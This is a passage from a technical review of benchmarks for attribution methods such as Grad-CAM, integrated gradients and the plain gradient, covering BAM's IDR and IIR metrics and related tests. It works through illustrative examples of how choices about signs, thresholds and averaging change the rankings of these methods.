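The first row depends on how the user reduces each word's gradient, which is a long vector, to one score. Papers often treat this choice as a minor detail. Using the vector's length worked very well for BERT, but averaging its entries, which lets positive and negative values cancel, reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46 across the datasets. Ignoring signs helped find the shortcut here, although it hid real changes in Sundararajan and Taly's digits.

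The 50% precision for the LSTM could mean that the gradient missed one of the two important words or that the model used only one. The accuracy test can't distinguish these cases, because every test text contains the complete shortcut, so a model that ignored the context word would still score 100%. Bastings and colleagues discouraged the model from relying on a single word by inserting one of the two into some ordinary training texts without changing their labels. Testing the trained model on similar texts would show whether it had learned to need both words. Integrated gradients found both words more often in the same LSTM, which suggests that the model used both, but that inference relies on one of the methods under test.

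### Which useless methods would pass?

We can compare the three designs by considering methods that explain nothing. In this illustration, the cue test compares the cue's average attribution between the two models.

| Useless method | Trained and random weights | Equivalent models | With and without a false cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank map | Fails | Passes | Shows no contrast |
| Edge detector | Fails | Passes | Shows no contrast |
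| Fresh noise on every run | Passes | Fails | Shows no contrast on average |
| Noise generated from the model's output | Passes | Passes | Shows no contrast on average |

The last method passes the first two tests because its map changes if and only if the output changes. Neither test specifies where the attribution should go, so they can expose a bad method but can't show that a map is correct. The cue test specifies a location, but only for the planted cue. A method could pass it by highlighting the hospital tag whenever a model predicted pre-puberty, without explaining anything else about the model.

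The designs also differ in how precisely they change a model. Randomising all the weights removes everything the network learned, so a change in the attribution map could come from losing any part of that. Shuffling the labels removes the relationship between images and classes, but the network still learns to recognise individual training images. Boggust and colleagues accordingly group label randomisation under label sensitivity and weight randomisation under model sensitivity.

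Planting a cue is meant to change only how a network uses that cue, but two networks trained separately may also differ in how they use other features. Training a second normal network on the same clean data from a different random start would show how much the maps vary without any cue. If the attribution of the hospital tag differs as much between the two normal networks as between a normal network and the one that uses the tag, the difference can't be credited to the cue.

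## Comparing an input with and without an unhelpful object: the input dependence rate

BAM's input dependence rate (IDR) compares attributions for two images given to the same network, which avoids unintended differences between separately trained models. The scene model receives a scene with an object pasted into it, and then the original scene. The object doesn't help the model identify the scene, so the region it covers should get less attribution than the same region in the original. IDR is the share of pairs in which this happens.

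### Calculating the rate

Yang and Kim define it as

IDR = (1/|X_cf|) · Σ 1[g_c(f, x_cf) < g_c(f, x_¬cf)],

where f is the scene model, x_cf is an image with the common feature (the object), and x_¬cf is the same scene without it. The sum runs over all the pairs, and |X_cf| is the number of pairs. The region average g_c uses the object's mask for both images, so it covers the dog in one and the bamboo behind the dog in the other. The term 1[·] equals 1 if the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. As with the MCS, only correctly classified images count.

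Here are four made-up pairs:

| Pair | Region average with object | Region average without object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Fail |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Fail |

Two of the four pass, so the IDR is 50%.

Yang and Kim interpret 1 − IDR as a false positive rate, the share of images in which a map would mislead people by highlighting an unimportant object. Pairs 2 and 3 don't fit this interpretation well. In pair 2, the object's region averages 0.70 out of 1, so most viewers would conclude that the model used the object, but the pair passes because the scene pixels scored even higher. Pair 3 fails although both values are too low for anyone to notice the highlighting. A safer interpretation of 1 − IDR is the share of pairs that a method puts in the wrong order.

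An advantage of the IDR over the MCS is that it stays the same when a method doubles all its values, because it counts only which value in each pair is larger. But rescaling each map separately can still reverse the order within a pair, just as it can between two models.

Some published IDR values are also reversed, so that lower is better. Li and colleagues use the name for the share of images in which the unhelpful object gets a high score.

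### What counts as guessing

Yang and Kim measured a baseline of 50% by replacing the object's mask with a random one. The object should not systematically change the average attribution in a random region, so that average should fall about as often as it rises.

Methods that ignore the model can still score far from 50%. A blank map gets 0% because a tie counts as a failure. An edge detector fails when a dog covers empty sky and passes when it covers dense bamboo, so its score depends on the scenes in the dataset. The segmentation program that could get a high MCS without using either model would also pass this test when the dog covers bamboo.

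### Results for six methods

Yang and Kim ran ten trials of 100 pairs each. They left out TCAV because it doesn't explain single images. Of the remaining six methods, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest IDR. Yang and Kim recommend these two for applications where false positives have serious consequences. They also point out that the plain gradient takes the least computation of all the methods and is a step in computing many of the others.

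The plain gradient did well on IDR despite its low MCS, which is possible because the MCS measures the size of a difference, whereas IDR counts only its direction. A method whose region average was 0.02 with the object and 0.03 without it in every pair would have an IDR of 100%.

Small differences in IDR could be due to chance. For a rate near 50%, a single trial of 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Using 1,000 different pairs would reduce it to about 3 points. A larger test would be easy to run, since PyPI lists 10,000 validation images with objects and 10,000 without.

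### Support and influence

The argument for expecting a lower score on the object has three premises:

1. Replacing the object with the original scene makes the model more confident in the correct scene class.
2. The object therefore supports that class less than the covered pixels do.
3. A correct attribution score measures support for the class.

The first premise is a measurement, and it holds in most pairs. The second follows from the first as long as the rest of the scene is present, which is the only condition measured. The third is a choice to measure support instead of influence in either direction, and the first premise doesn't show that the object had less influence than the scene pixels.

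Suppose the covered bamboo adds 2 to the score for "bamboo forest" and the dog subtracts 3. Replacing the dog with the bamboo raises the class score by 5, so this pair satisfies the first two premises. Whether a correct map passes depends on how it treats the minus sign:

| Treatment of scores | Dog | Covered bamboo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sign | −3 | 2 | Pass |
| Set negative scores to zero | 0 | 2 | Pass |
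| Take absolute values | 3 | 2 | Fail |

The absolute values describe the influence correctly, because the dog changed the class score more than the bamboo did, but IDR still counts this as a false positive.

Evidence against a class does occur in real classifiers. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) reports that removing the regions its method had marked as negative evidence made a classifier more confident. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) excludes absolute gradients from its comparison because they do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

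Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions because they are interested in false positives. In the example above, this gives the same result as keeping the signs, but the results can differ when some parts of the object have positive attributions and others have negative ones. Suppose the dog's head adds 3 and its body subtracts 6, while the bamboo adds 2, all as totals over the same region. The dog as a whole still subtracts 3, but setting negative attributions to zero before averaging leaves only the head's 3, which is more than the bamboo's 2. The pair now fails even though the dog supports the class less than the bamboo does.

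Grad-CAM's maps have no negative values, so the rule doesn't change them. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) explains that Grad-CAM's designers attributed negative gradients to other classes, and argues instead that the size of both positive and negative gradients matters. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) found in its tests that the best treatment of negative scores depended on the method. Integrated gradients did best with absolute values, so BAM's rule may put it at a disadvantage.

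### What a positive gradient means

The rule is hardest to justify for the plain gradient, whose sign shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. *A matter of attitude* (2023) recommends drawing a separate map for each sign.

Keeping only the positive gradients therefore makes the result depend on how the image file stores brightness. If 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and the model were adjusted to match, every gradient would change sign. The rule would then keep the pixels it had discarded, even though the picture and the model's outputs would be the same.

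The plain gradient's high IDR can also be read more favourably. Gradient maps are speckled, and if the positive and negative gradients in a region cancel out, the average of the positive part is half the average absolute value. BAM's rule then measures how sensitive the model is to the region, which is closer to influence than to support. A high IDR would then suggest that the scene model is less sensitive to small changes in the objects than to small changes in the pixels they cover.

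Yang and Kim argue in an appendix that when an object appears in every class, training makes the model's gradient with respect to that object small. If so, there would be good reason to expect the object to have little influence as well as little support. But they checked the model by removing objects and did not measure its sensitivity to them, so the only evidence that the gradient is small is the output of one of the methods being tested.

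### Why a correct method may score below 100%

The first premise fails in about a fifth of the pairs, those where restoring the scene didn't raise the model's confidence. If a correct method passed all the pairs in which confidence rose and half of the rest, its IDR would be 79.5% + 10.25%, or about 90%. The segmentation program could score higher than this without using the model, so an IDR of 98% is not necessarily better than one of 90%.

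Confidence is also an insensitive measure when a model is nearly certain. In the first version of their paper, Yang and Kim compared the scene model's outputs with and without the object using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For images where the predicted scene stayed the same, the median divergence was 7.7 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that the object had practically no effect.

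However, a class score can change a lot while its probability stays close to 1. If the correct class's score drops by 5, as in the example of the dog and the bamboo, and its log-odds therefore fall from 22 to 17, the divergence is either 4 × 10⁻⁸ or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, depending on which image comes first in the formula. Yang and Kim's median is between these values, so the objects could still make a considerable difference to the class score.

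A simple improvement would be to record the class score for both images in each pair and calculate IDR only for the pairs in which restoring the scene raised that score. A correct method that measures support should then have an IDR close to 100%. Reporting the other pairs separately would reveal methods that give the object a low attribution even when the model relied on it.

### Editing one attribute of a text

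Researchers can also make pairs of texts by changing only one attribute. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote each in a male, a female and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her aunt" became "He touches the heart of his aunt". They trained versions of the language model BERT to identify the gender and measured what share of each sentence's attribution fell on the altered words.

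Integrated gradients scored highest of the attribution methods on all the BERT models, but a baseline that used only the covariance between words and labels, not the model, scored higher still. This is possible because Wilming and colleagues deliberately define the right answer by what determines the label rather than the model's prediction. Their test also differs from IDR by scoring each sentence separately instead of comparing the attributions of a pair.

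In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) derive the correct answer from the model's own predictions. Their benchmark contains 3,247 pairs of texts of about 300 to 350 words each, divided among three tasks. The explained model predicts the risk of workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from posts describing medical symptoms, and an applicant's quality from personal statements for job applications.

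To build each pair, Toker and colleagues first use a set of equations to assign values to concepts such as age, education and work experience, with some concepts depending on others and on random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses these values, following a template and a description of the text's author. To make the second text, they change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same noise, template and author description. The difference between the model's predictions for the two texts is the reference effect of the change.

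The main new metric, order-faithfulness, checks whether an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text. If changing work experience raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.30 and changing race raises it by 0.05, the explanation should give work experience the higher score. Only the order matters, so scores of 8 and 3 would be as good as 0.30 and 0.05. The metric is the share of the model's possible classes for which the order is right. Random scores should get about 0.5.

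Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The methods score concepts instead of individual words. These are the average results for five that explain individual predictions:

| Method | How it estimates the effect of a change | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned network | Finds the most similar text with the new value, using a network trained on the task | 0.74 |
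| Matching by predicted concepts | Finds a text with the new value and similar predictions for the other concepts | 0.69 |
| Matching by general text similarity | Finds the most similar text with the new value, using a general sentence encoder | 0.65 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Has a language model edit the text | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (symptom posts only) | Removes the concept from the model's internal activations | 0.46 |

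Even the best method put about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order, and the last two did no better than guessing.

Anyone designing the metric also has to choose whether it measures support (signed effects) or influence (absolute effects). For individual predictions, order-faithfulness keeps the signs, so a change that raises a class's probability by 0.1 ranks above one that lowers it by 0.4. For global explanations, which rank concepts by their overall importance, Toker and colleagues add up absolute effects, so the second change would rank higher. Both choices are reasonable, but a method that does well on one ranking may do badly on the other.

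### What "holding the rest fixed" means

Generated counterfactuals did much better on CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews in which people edited each review to change one concept. They beat matching there but did worse than matching in LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, and that this doesn't help when the reference text comes from a set of equations.

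The two kinds of pairs also measure different things. In LIBERTy's job applications, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change both. A model that ignored gender but used education could still show an effect of gender. That effect correctly reflects what the model would have predicted if the applicant had been a man, but it would wrongly suggest that the model used the words that reveal gender. A careful human edit is a better test of whether the model used those words. It is also closer to pasting a dog into a scene, which changes only the pixels the dog covers.

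In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used smaller edits to make 100 pairs, either deleting the only emotional word from a sentence or adding an emotional clause to a neutral one. They then tested whether attribution methods could find which of GPT-2 Small's internal features had changed. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many parts meant to be easier to interpret.

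They first checked whether GPT-2 had responded to the edits as expected, by comparing its preference for the next word "wonderful" over "awful" before and after each edit. The preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. As with BAM's pairs, an obvious change to the input didn't always have the expected effect on the model, so a correct explanation wouldn't always show the expected change either.

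The attribution methods found the changed features fairly well after additions, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After deletions, they scored 0.52. One likely reason is that deleting a word switches off the features that responded to it, so a method has little to find in the edited sentence. IDR avoids this problem because it runs the method on both images, including the one where the dog doesn't cover the bamboo.

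## Comparing inputs that give the same output: the input independence rate

BAM's third metric, the input independence rate (IIR), uses pairs of images in which a region's attribution should stay about the same, whereas IDR uses pairs in which it should change. Yang and Kim add a visible dog to a scene and adjust the dog's pixels until the network gives every class almost the same score as it did without the dog. They reason that if the dog doesn't affect the output, an attribution map that highlights it would mislead people. The software's PyPI page (*bam-intp*) calls such patches "functionally insignificant".

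The metric works on any network whose gradients the tester can compute, and it doesn't need BAM's images or models. For the published results, Yang and Kim used a network trained on scenes without pasted objects.

### Images that a network can't tell apart

Researchers can find such a dog because image classifiers ignore much of what people see. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can also run in reverse. Its output has as many numbers as the input image, but only 1,000 of them are class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the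 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18. A ResNet-152 can't run in reverse, but Jacobsen and colleagues got approximately the same result with one by optimising the pixels.

They partly blame the training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that could help.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, turned one image into another in small steps, removing the part of each step along the gradient. A ResNet-50 kept predicting "goose" with very high confidence while the image came to look like a Scottish terrier to people. Their procedure preserves the confidence in one class, whereas Yang and Kim try to preserve the scores of all classes.

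### Searching for the patch

Yang and Kim look for a change δ to image x that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ − η₁‖δ‖₂ + R,

where f(x) is the list of class scores and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The first term keeps the scores close to their original values. The second rewards a large change, because otherwise δ = 0 would be a perfect solution. Yang and Kim set η₁ to 0.01 and report that the search is robust to this choice. The last term is meant to keep the picture natural:

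R = η₂[(x + δ − p_h)⁺ + (p_l − x − δ)⁺] + η₃ Σ δ ⊙ (J − I_c).

Here p_l and p_h are the lowest and highest valid pixel values, such as 0 and 255, the superscript ⁺ replaces negative values with zero, and J is a mask of ones. The η₂ term penalises pixels outside the valid range, and the η₃ term penalises changes outside the region c. As printed, the η₃ term adds up signed changes, so darkening pixels outside the region would lower the penalty. Yang and Kim presumably meant to add up the sizes of the changes.

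Gradient descent starts from an image of a dog and can change its pixels only slightly, so the result still looks like a dog. Such a limit makes it harder to match the scores. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generates images to match a network's response to another image, and reports that they were much less effective when the change was limited to 8/255 of the pixel range. However, Yang and Kim say they verified that a suitable patch exists for any input.

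In their example, adding the patch produced a change in the class scores with a norm of 0.2, compared with 31.9 for the original scores. The change is also small in terms of probabilities, which matters because the norm isn't an ideal measure. Adding 10 to every class score would change the norm without changing any probability. The gap between any two class scores can change by at most 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28, so a class with a probability of 90% would stay between about 87% and 92%.

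### Calculating the rate

IIR is the share of correctly classified images in which the region's average attribution changes by less than a threshold t:

IIR = (1/|X_corr|) · Σ 1[ |g_c(f, x + δ) − g_c(f, x)| / g_c(f, x) < t ].

Yang and Kim set t to 10%. Here are four made-up pairs:

| Region average without patch | Region average with patch | Relative change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 7.5% | Pass |
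| 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% | Fail |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 25% | Fail |
| 0.010 | 0.012 | 20% | Fail |

The IIR is 25%. Yang and Kim interpret 1 − IIR as a false positive rate, but only the second pair is clearly a false positive. In the third, the dog gets less attribution than the scene did, and in the fourth, the change is too small to notice.

They chose the 10% threshold by eye, because above it they could clearly see the difference in some methods' maps, and they note that the right threshold depends on the viewers and the application. But visibility depends more on the absolute change in brightness than the relative change. The region brightens by 0.03 in the first pair, which passes, but by only 0.002 in the last, which fails.

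Dividing by the original average keeps the result the same when a method doubles all its values, but it makes the metric unstable when that average is close to zero. With the averages that Li and colleagues found for objects under the scene model, a change of 0.01 would be about 4% of the average for Grad-CAM, 34% for integrated gradients and 53% for the plain gradient. This favours Grad-CAM, but it can't explain all of BAM's results, because the plain gradient also did well.

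### Results and the role of the input

Yang and Kim ran ten trials of 100 pairs and report that every method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the patch much more attribution in over 80% of the examples. The dog stood out in the maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Ranking the methods by their average relative change over 100 images gave roughly the same order. Yang and Kim give a baseline for guessing for IDR but not for the input independence rate.

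They suggest that methods that depend directly on the input, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients, respond to the dog because it is so visible. For example, if a pixel's gradient stays at 0.5 while its brightness rises from 0.4 to 0.8, gradient times input doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the pixel's brightness, and the two methods can give very similar results in practice. In models of brain scans, *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.96 between them, while the plain gradient's correlation with either was negligible or slightly negative.

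Yang and Kim conclude that their result calls into question the common practice of multiplying an explanation by the input image. But this multiplication can't fully account for the result, because SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation don't use it. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges, and a pasted dog adds edges. SmoothGrad may have a different problem, since it averages over noisy copies of the image and the search matched the scores only for the original image.

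Multiplying by the input can also help. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) combined 26 sets of results from different datasets, models and test protocols, and gradient times input ranked first of eight methods. The paper suggests that the multiplication makes attributions more stable when the input is perturbed, which is almost the opposite of Yang and Kim's criticism.

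### Do equal outputs imply equal attributions?

IIR is based on the assumption that if two images produce the same output, a correct method should give the region about the same average attribution in both. Yang and Kim argue that the search moves the image perpendicular to the gradient, and that the gradient is fixed because the model is fixed. The gradient of a linear model is fixed, but in most networks it changes with the image even though the weights don't. Balasubramanian and colleagues recalculate the gradient at every step, and add a small correction because even a perpendicular step can lower the confidence where the function curves.

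For example, suppose f = x₁x₂, the region contains both pixels, and the input moves from (1, 2) to (0.5, 4):

| | Input (1, 2) | Input (0.5, 4) | Change in region average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 | |
| Plain gradient | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) | +50% |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | None |

The plain gradient fails and gradient times input passes, the opposite of what Yang and Kim found. Both methods are working as intended.

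Influences within the region can also cancel. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ and the input moves from (1, 1) to (3, −1). The output stays at 2, and the scores from gradient times input change from (1, 1) to (3, −1). Whether the method passes depends on how the tester averages them:

| Region average | Input (1, 1) | Input (3, −1) | Change | Result at t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | 1 | 1 | None | Pass |
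| Positive scores only | 1 | 1.5 | +50% | Fail |
| Absolute scores | 1 | 2 | +100% | Fail |

Pixels can each influence the output even when their effects cancel. At (3, −1), setting the first pixel to zero would lower the output from 2 to −1, so it is correct for a map to highlight that pixel more strongly than before. The signed average measures the region's net support and the absolute average measures its total influence, but BAM's average of positive scores measures neither.

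The search for a patch may well produce this kind of cancellation. It starts with a dog that may change the class scores, then adjusts the pixels until the scores return to their original values. If the dog's head lowers the score for "bamboo forest" by 3, the search can leave the head unchanged and change the body so that it raises the score by 3. Measuring the network's output for the dog before the search, and again with only half of the finished patch in place, would show how often this happens.

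Signed averages account for cancellation but not redundancy. Suppose f = max(r, s), where r is the evidence for a class inside the region and s is the evidence elsewhere. If s = 2 and the patch raises r from 0 to 2, the output stays at 2. With a baseline of zero, the region's Shapley value rises from 0 to 1, because the region now contains enough evidence to produce the output on its own. If a method satisfies completeness, inputs with equal outputs have scores with the same total, but the region's share of that total can still change.

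Part (b) of the sensitivity axiom, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* calls dummy, requires a feature that never affects the output to score zero. The patch meets a much weaker condition, because it makes no difference to the output in one image but may change it in others. A low IIR is therefore a reason to examine a method's maps, but it doesn't prove that they contain false positives.

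### Useless maps that pass

A map that gives every pixel a score of 0.5 has an IIR of 100%. Random noise generated anew for each input has an IIR of nearly 100%. If a region has 1,000 pixels with random scores between 0 and 1, its average typically changes by less than 3% from one map to the next, well within the threshold. This may raise the IIR of the plain gradient, whose maps are speckled. A blank map has no defined IIR, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

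The constant map and the noise would both have an MCS close to 0, so IIR needs to be read alongside MCS. Yang and Kim likewise call their metrics complementary.

The optimised images also lack one of BAM's advantages over deletion tests, because Yang and Kim's network for IIR never saw a dog pasted into a scene during training, with or without optimised pixels. This doesn't invalidate the test, since a correct method should explain the network's response to any image, but it makes it harder to predict how often a method would mislead people about ordinary photographs.

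### Small changes and visible ones

Li and colleagues consider IIR an extension of stability metrics and leave it out of their experiments. Stability metrics test whether a map stays similar when the input changes slightly. One of them, max-sensitivity, is

max over ‖δ‖ < r of ‖e(f, x + δ) − e(f, x)‖,

the largest change in the map that any perturbation smaller than r can cause. Testers estimate it by trying many random perturbations. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose explanations change completely within seconds although the scene looks the same, which would confuse the passengers.

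Max-sensitivity covers the whole map, and its formula doesn't check that the output stays the same. IIR covers one region, uses a visible change, and takes the output into account when searching for that change. IIR is therefore more relevant to whether a map would mislead people about a recognisable object.

Neither metric allows for cases where the correct explanation changes. If f(x) = |x| and x moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the output stays the same, but the gradient changes from 1 to −1. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) argues that attribution methods can't meet the targets of max-sensitivity and similar benchmarks in practice.

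### Generating features that a network ignores

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, also use optimisation to create a feature that shouldn't matter, but they check it in more than one context. They start with an image X of random noise and a network trained on ImageNet. They generate one patch, p, that activates class a, and a second patch, q, that activates class b while also minimising

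[Φₐ(X with p and q) − Φₐ(X with p)]² + [Φₐ(X with q) − Φₐ(X)]²,

where Φₐ is the output for class a. The second patch is a null feature for class a, meaning that adding it leaves that output unchanged whether or not the first patch is there. This excludes the redundancy in max(r, s), where r makes no difference when s = 2 but does when s = 0. And because the optimisation works directly on the trained network, Khakzar and colleagues don't have to assume that the network learned the features a dataset's designer intended.

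They generated 1,000 images and measured the attribution of the null patch relative to the total. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the network, scored above 1, so the figures aren't simple shares, and the order of the methods is more informative than the exact values. Lower is better:

| Method | Null-feature score |
|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation (finds the smallest region that preserves the prediction) | 0.047 |
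| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

Grad-CAM does well on Khakzar and colleagues' test, as it did on IIR, but the plain gradient is near the bottom. One reason is that IIR compares the same region in two maps, while their test compares the null patch with the rest of one map. A method that highlights everything equally therefore passes on IIR but fails their test.

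The null-feature test also puts the plain gradient at a disadvantage, because the test defines importance as the effect of removing a feature, while the gradient measures the effect of a small change. Suppose the output is 5 + p − p², where p is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Removing the feature leaves the output at 5, but the gradient at p = 1 is −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the feature a score of 0, which matches the effect of removing it.

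Khakzar and colleagues say their framework guarantees that the null feature doesn't contribute. Even if the optimisation succeeds perfectly, the guarantee covers only the patch as a whole. In the model 5 + x₁ + x₂, changing a patch from (0, 0) to (2, −2) leaves the output the same, although each pixel's change affects it. Treating the parts of the patch as separate features would catch this, but with ten features in an image, each part would need checking against 512 combinations of the others, and Khakzar and colleagues already found it hard to balance the terms in their optimisation.

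The result also depends on what else is in the image. When a single patch was left in the image and it was a null feature for the class being explained, only Grad-CAM clearly avoided highlighting it. Extremal perturbation highlighted the patch, although it had the best score when there were two patches.

### Revealing the images step by step

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) starts with the same uninformative picture for two images, reveals them in matching steps, and compares the outputs along the way. If the complete images produce almost the same output, any earlier difference between the outputs counts as "fragility". DECAF also measures "contradiction", but only for pairs whose final outputs differ, so this measure doesn't apply to cancellation in an IIR pair.

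Fragility can detect cancellation, depending on how the images are revealed. Suppose f is again x₁ + x₂, and the inputs (1, 1) and (3, −1) are revealed from (0, 0). If both pixels change gradually together, the two outputs are equal at every step and the fragility is zero. If the first pixel appears before the second, the outputs at the halfway point are 1 and 3. In You's experiments on photographs with swapped backgrounds, fragility was more than four times as high when the images were revealed patch by patch as when they were blended in gradually.

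The photographs also show that a network can respond differently to two inputs even when its outputs are equal. You selected pairs in which replacing the background changed the probability of the correct class by less than 0.02, then tested whether other distortions, such as blur or noise, could substantially change the prediction. Fragility separated the sensitive pairs from the rest with a score of 0.878, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

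Fragility is a single number for each pair and doesn't identify the cause of the response, so it can't determine how much attribution a region should get. A tester could still use fragility to improve IIR by revealing each pair in several orders and discarding any patch that affects the output along the way. This would remove many of the cases where a correct map should change.

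## How the choice of comparison statistic changes the ranking of methods

In Yang and Kim's results, the plain gradient is one of the two best methods on IDR and IIR but does poorly on MCS. The three metrics compare different things, so all three results can be accurate. A ranking can also change when the maps, images and models stay the same and only the calculation differs.

### Difference, ratio or rate

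Suppose methods P and Q give a region these average attributions under two models, the first of which relies on the region more:

| | P | Q | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average under the first model | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Average under the second model | 0.35 | 0.05 | |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.15 | P |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 4.0 | Q |
| Correct order | Yes | Yes | Tie |

The difference, which MCS uses, favours P partly because its map is brighter. A ratio removes this advantage but becomes unstable when the second average is near zero. If Q's second average fell from 0.05 to 0.01, its ratio would rise from 4 to 20, although the region would look dark either way. A rate such as IDR considers only the order of the two averages, so it can't distinguish P from Q. The correct order is enough for software that only sorts features, but a person looking at the maps needs a difference they can see.

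### Averaging before or after comparing

A few images can produce most of a mean difference. Here are two more made-up methods, tested on ten images. The gap is the region's average under the first model minus its average under the second:

| | Gap on images 1–2 | Gap on images 3–10 | Mean gap | Images in the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 20% |
| S | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 100% |

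R's mean gap is four times as large, but R gives the wrong order on most images. MCS is a mean gap, so it would help to also report the share of images with a positive gap.

Averaging over images before or after taking a difference gives the same result, as long as both averages cover the same images, but the order matters for ratios. If the region averages are 0.80 and 0.40 on one image and 0.020 and 0.001 on another, the ratio of the means is about 2, but the mean of the ratios is 11.

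Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) convert attribution scores to ranks before combining images in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They test whether a classifier, such as one that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, relies on features related to the patient's sex. They compare the classifier with a model trained to predict sex and with a disease model trained on balanced data. For each model, they rank the regions of every image by mean attribution and take each region's median rank over all the images. They then correlate these median ranks between models.

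Ranking regions within each image before aggregating keeps a few extreme maps from dominating the result. If region A scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in three images and region B scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, A has the higher mean, but B has the better median rank because it scores higher in two of the three images.

The tested model and the sex model might have similar profiles only because both rely on the centre of the image. To control for this, Achara and colleagues also calculate a partial correlation, which removes what the two profiles share with the balanced model's profile. For example, if the profiles of the tested and sex models correlate at 0.70 with each other, but at 0.90 and 0.75 with the balanced model's, the partial correlation is only 0.09.

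### Signs, thresholds and random regions

The treatment of negative scores can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a region's two pixels score 0.6 and −0.4 under the model that relies on it more, and 0.3 and 0.1 under the other:

| Scores averaged | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Positive only | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Absolute | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

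The choice of threshold can also change how methods rank on IIR, the share of pairs in which a region's attribution changes by less than 10%. Suppose one method's attributions change by 4%, 6%, 30% and 40% in four pairs, and another's by 12%, 14%, 15% and 18%. The first method leads by 50% to 0% at a threshold of 10%, but the second leads by 100% to 50% at a threshold of 20%. A plot of IIR against the threshold would show such a reversal.

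Li and colleagues found that max-sensitivity, the largest change in a map under small perturbations, depends on the size of the perturbation. With small perturbations, the most stable methods were occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time and records the fall in the class score, and RISE, which averages many random masks weighted by the class score each produces. With larger perturbations the order changed, and the most stable methods were RISE and contrastive excitation backpropagation. This comparison used only five images.

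A random region provides a baseline for MCS, but Yang and Kim rank the methods by the uncorrected score. Subtracting the baseline can change the ranking. For example, a method with an MCS of 0.50 and a baseline of 0.40 would rank above one with an MCS of 0.30 and a baseline of 0.02, although the second has more contrast specific to the object (0.28 against 0.10).

### A larger BAM and a modified score

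To build eBAM, an extension of BAM, Li and colleagues started with all 80 object classes in MSCOCO and 100 scene classes from MiniPlaces. They placed each cut-out object on a black background and kept it only if a detector recognised it with more than 50% confidence. They then dropped object classes with fewer than 500 usable cut-outs, leaving 53, and discarded scene images in which the detector found an object. This produced 5,300 combinations of object and scene, with 2,646,328 training images and 378,830 evaluation images. They left out attribution methods that alter the input, such as RISE, because these would have taken too long on so many images.

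To remove what they saw as Grad-CAM's unfair advantage on MCS, they proposed the model contrast ratio (MCR), which compares the object's share of each map:

MCR = (1/|X_corr|) · Σ [A_c(f_o, x)/A(f_o, x) − A_c(f_s, x)/A(f_s, x)],

where A_c is the total attribution inside the object's region, A is the total for the whole map, and f_o and f_s are the object and scene models. The published formula mistakenly has the object model in both terms, which would make every score zero. It also has the region's mean where the description and the size of the results imply its total.

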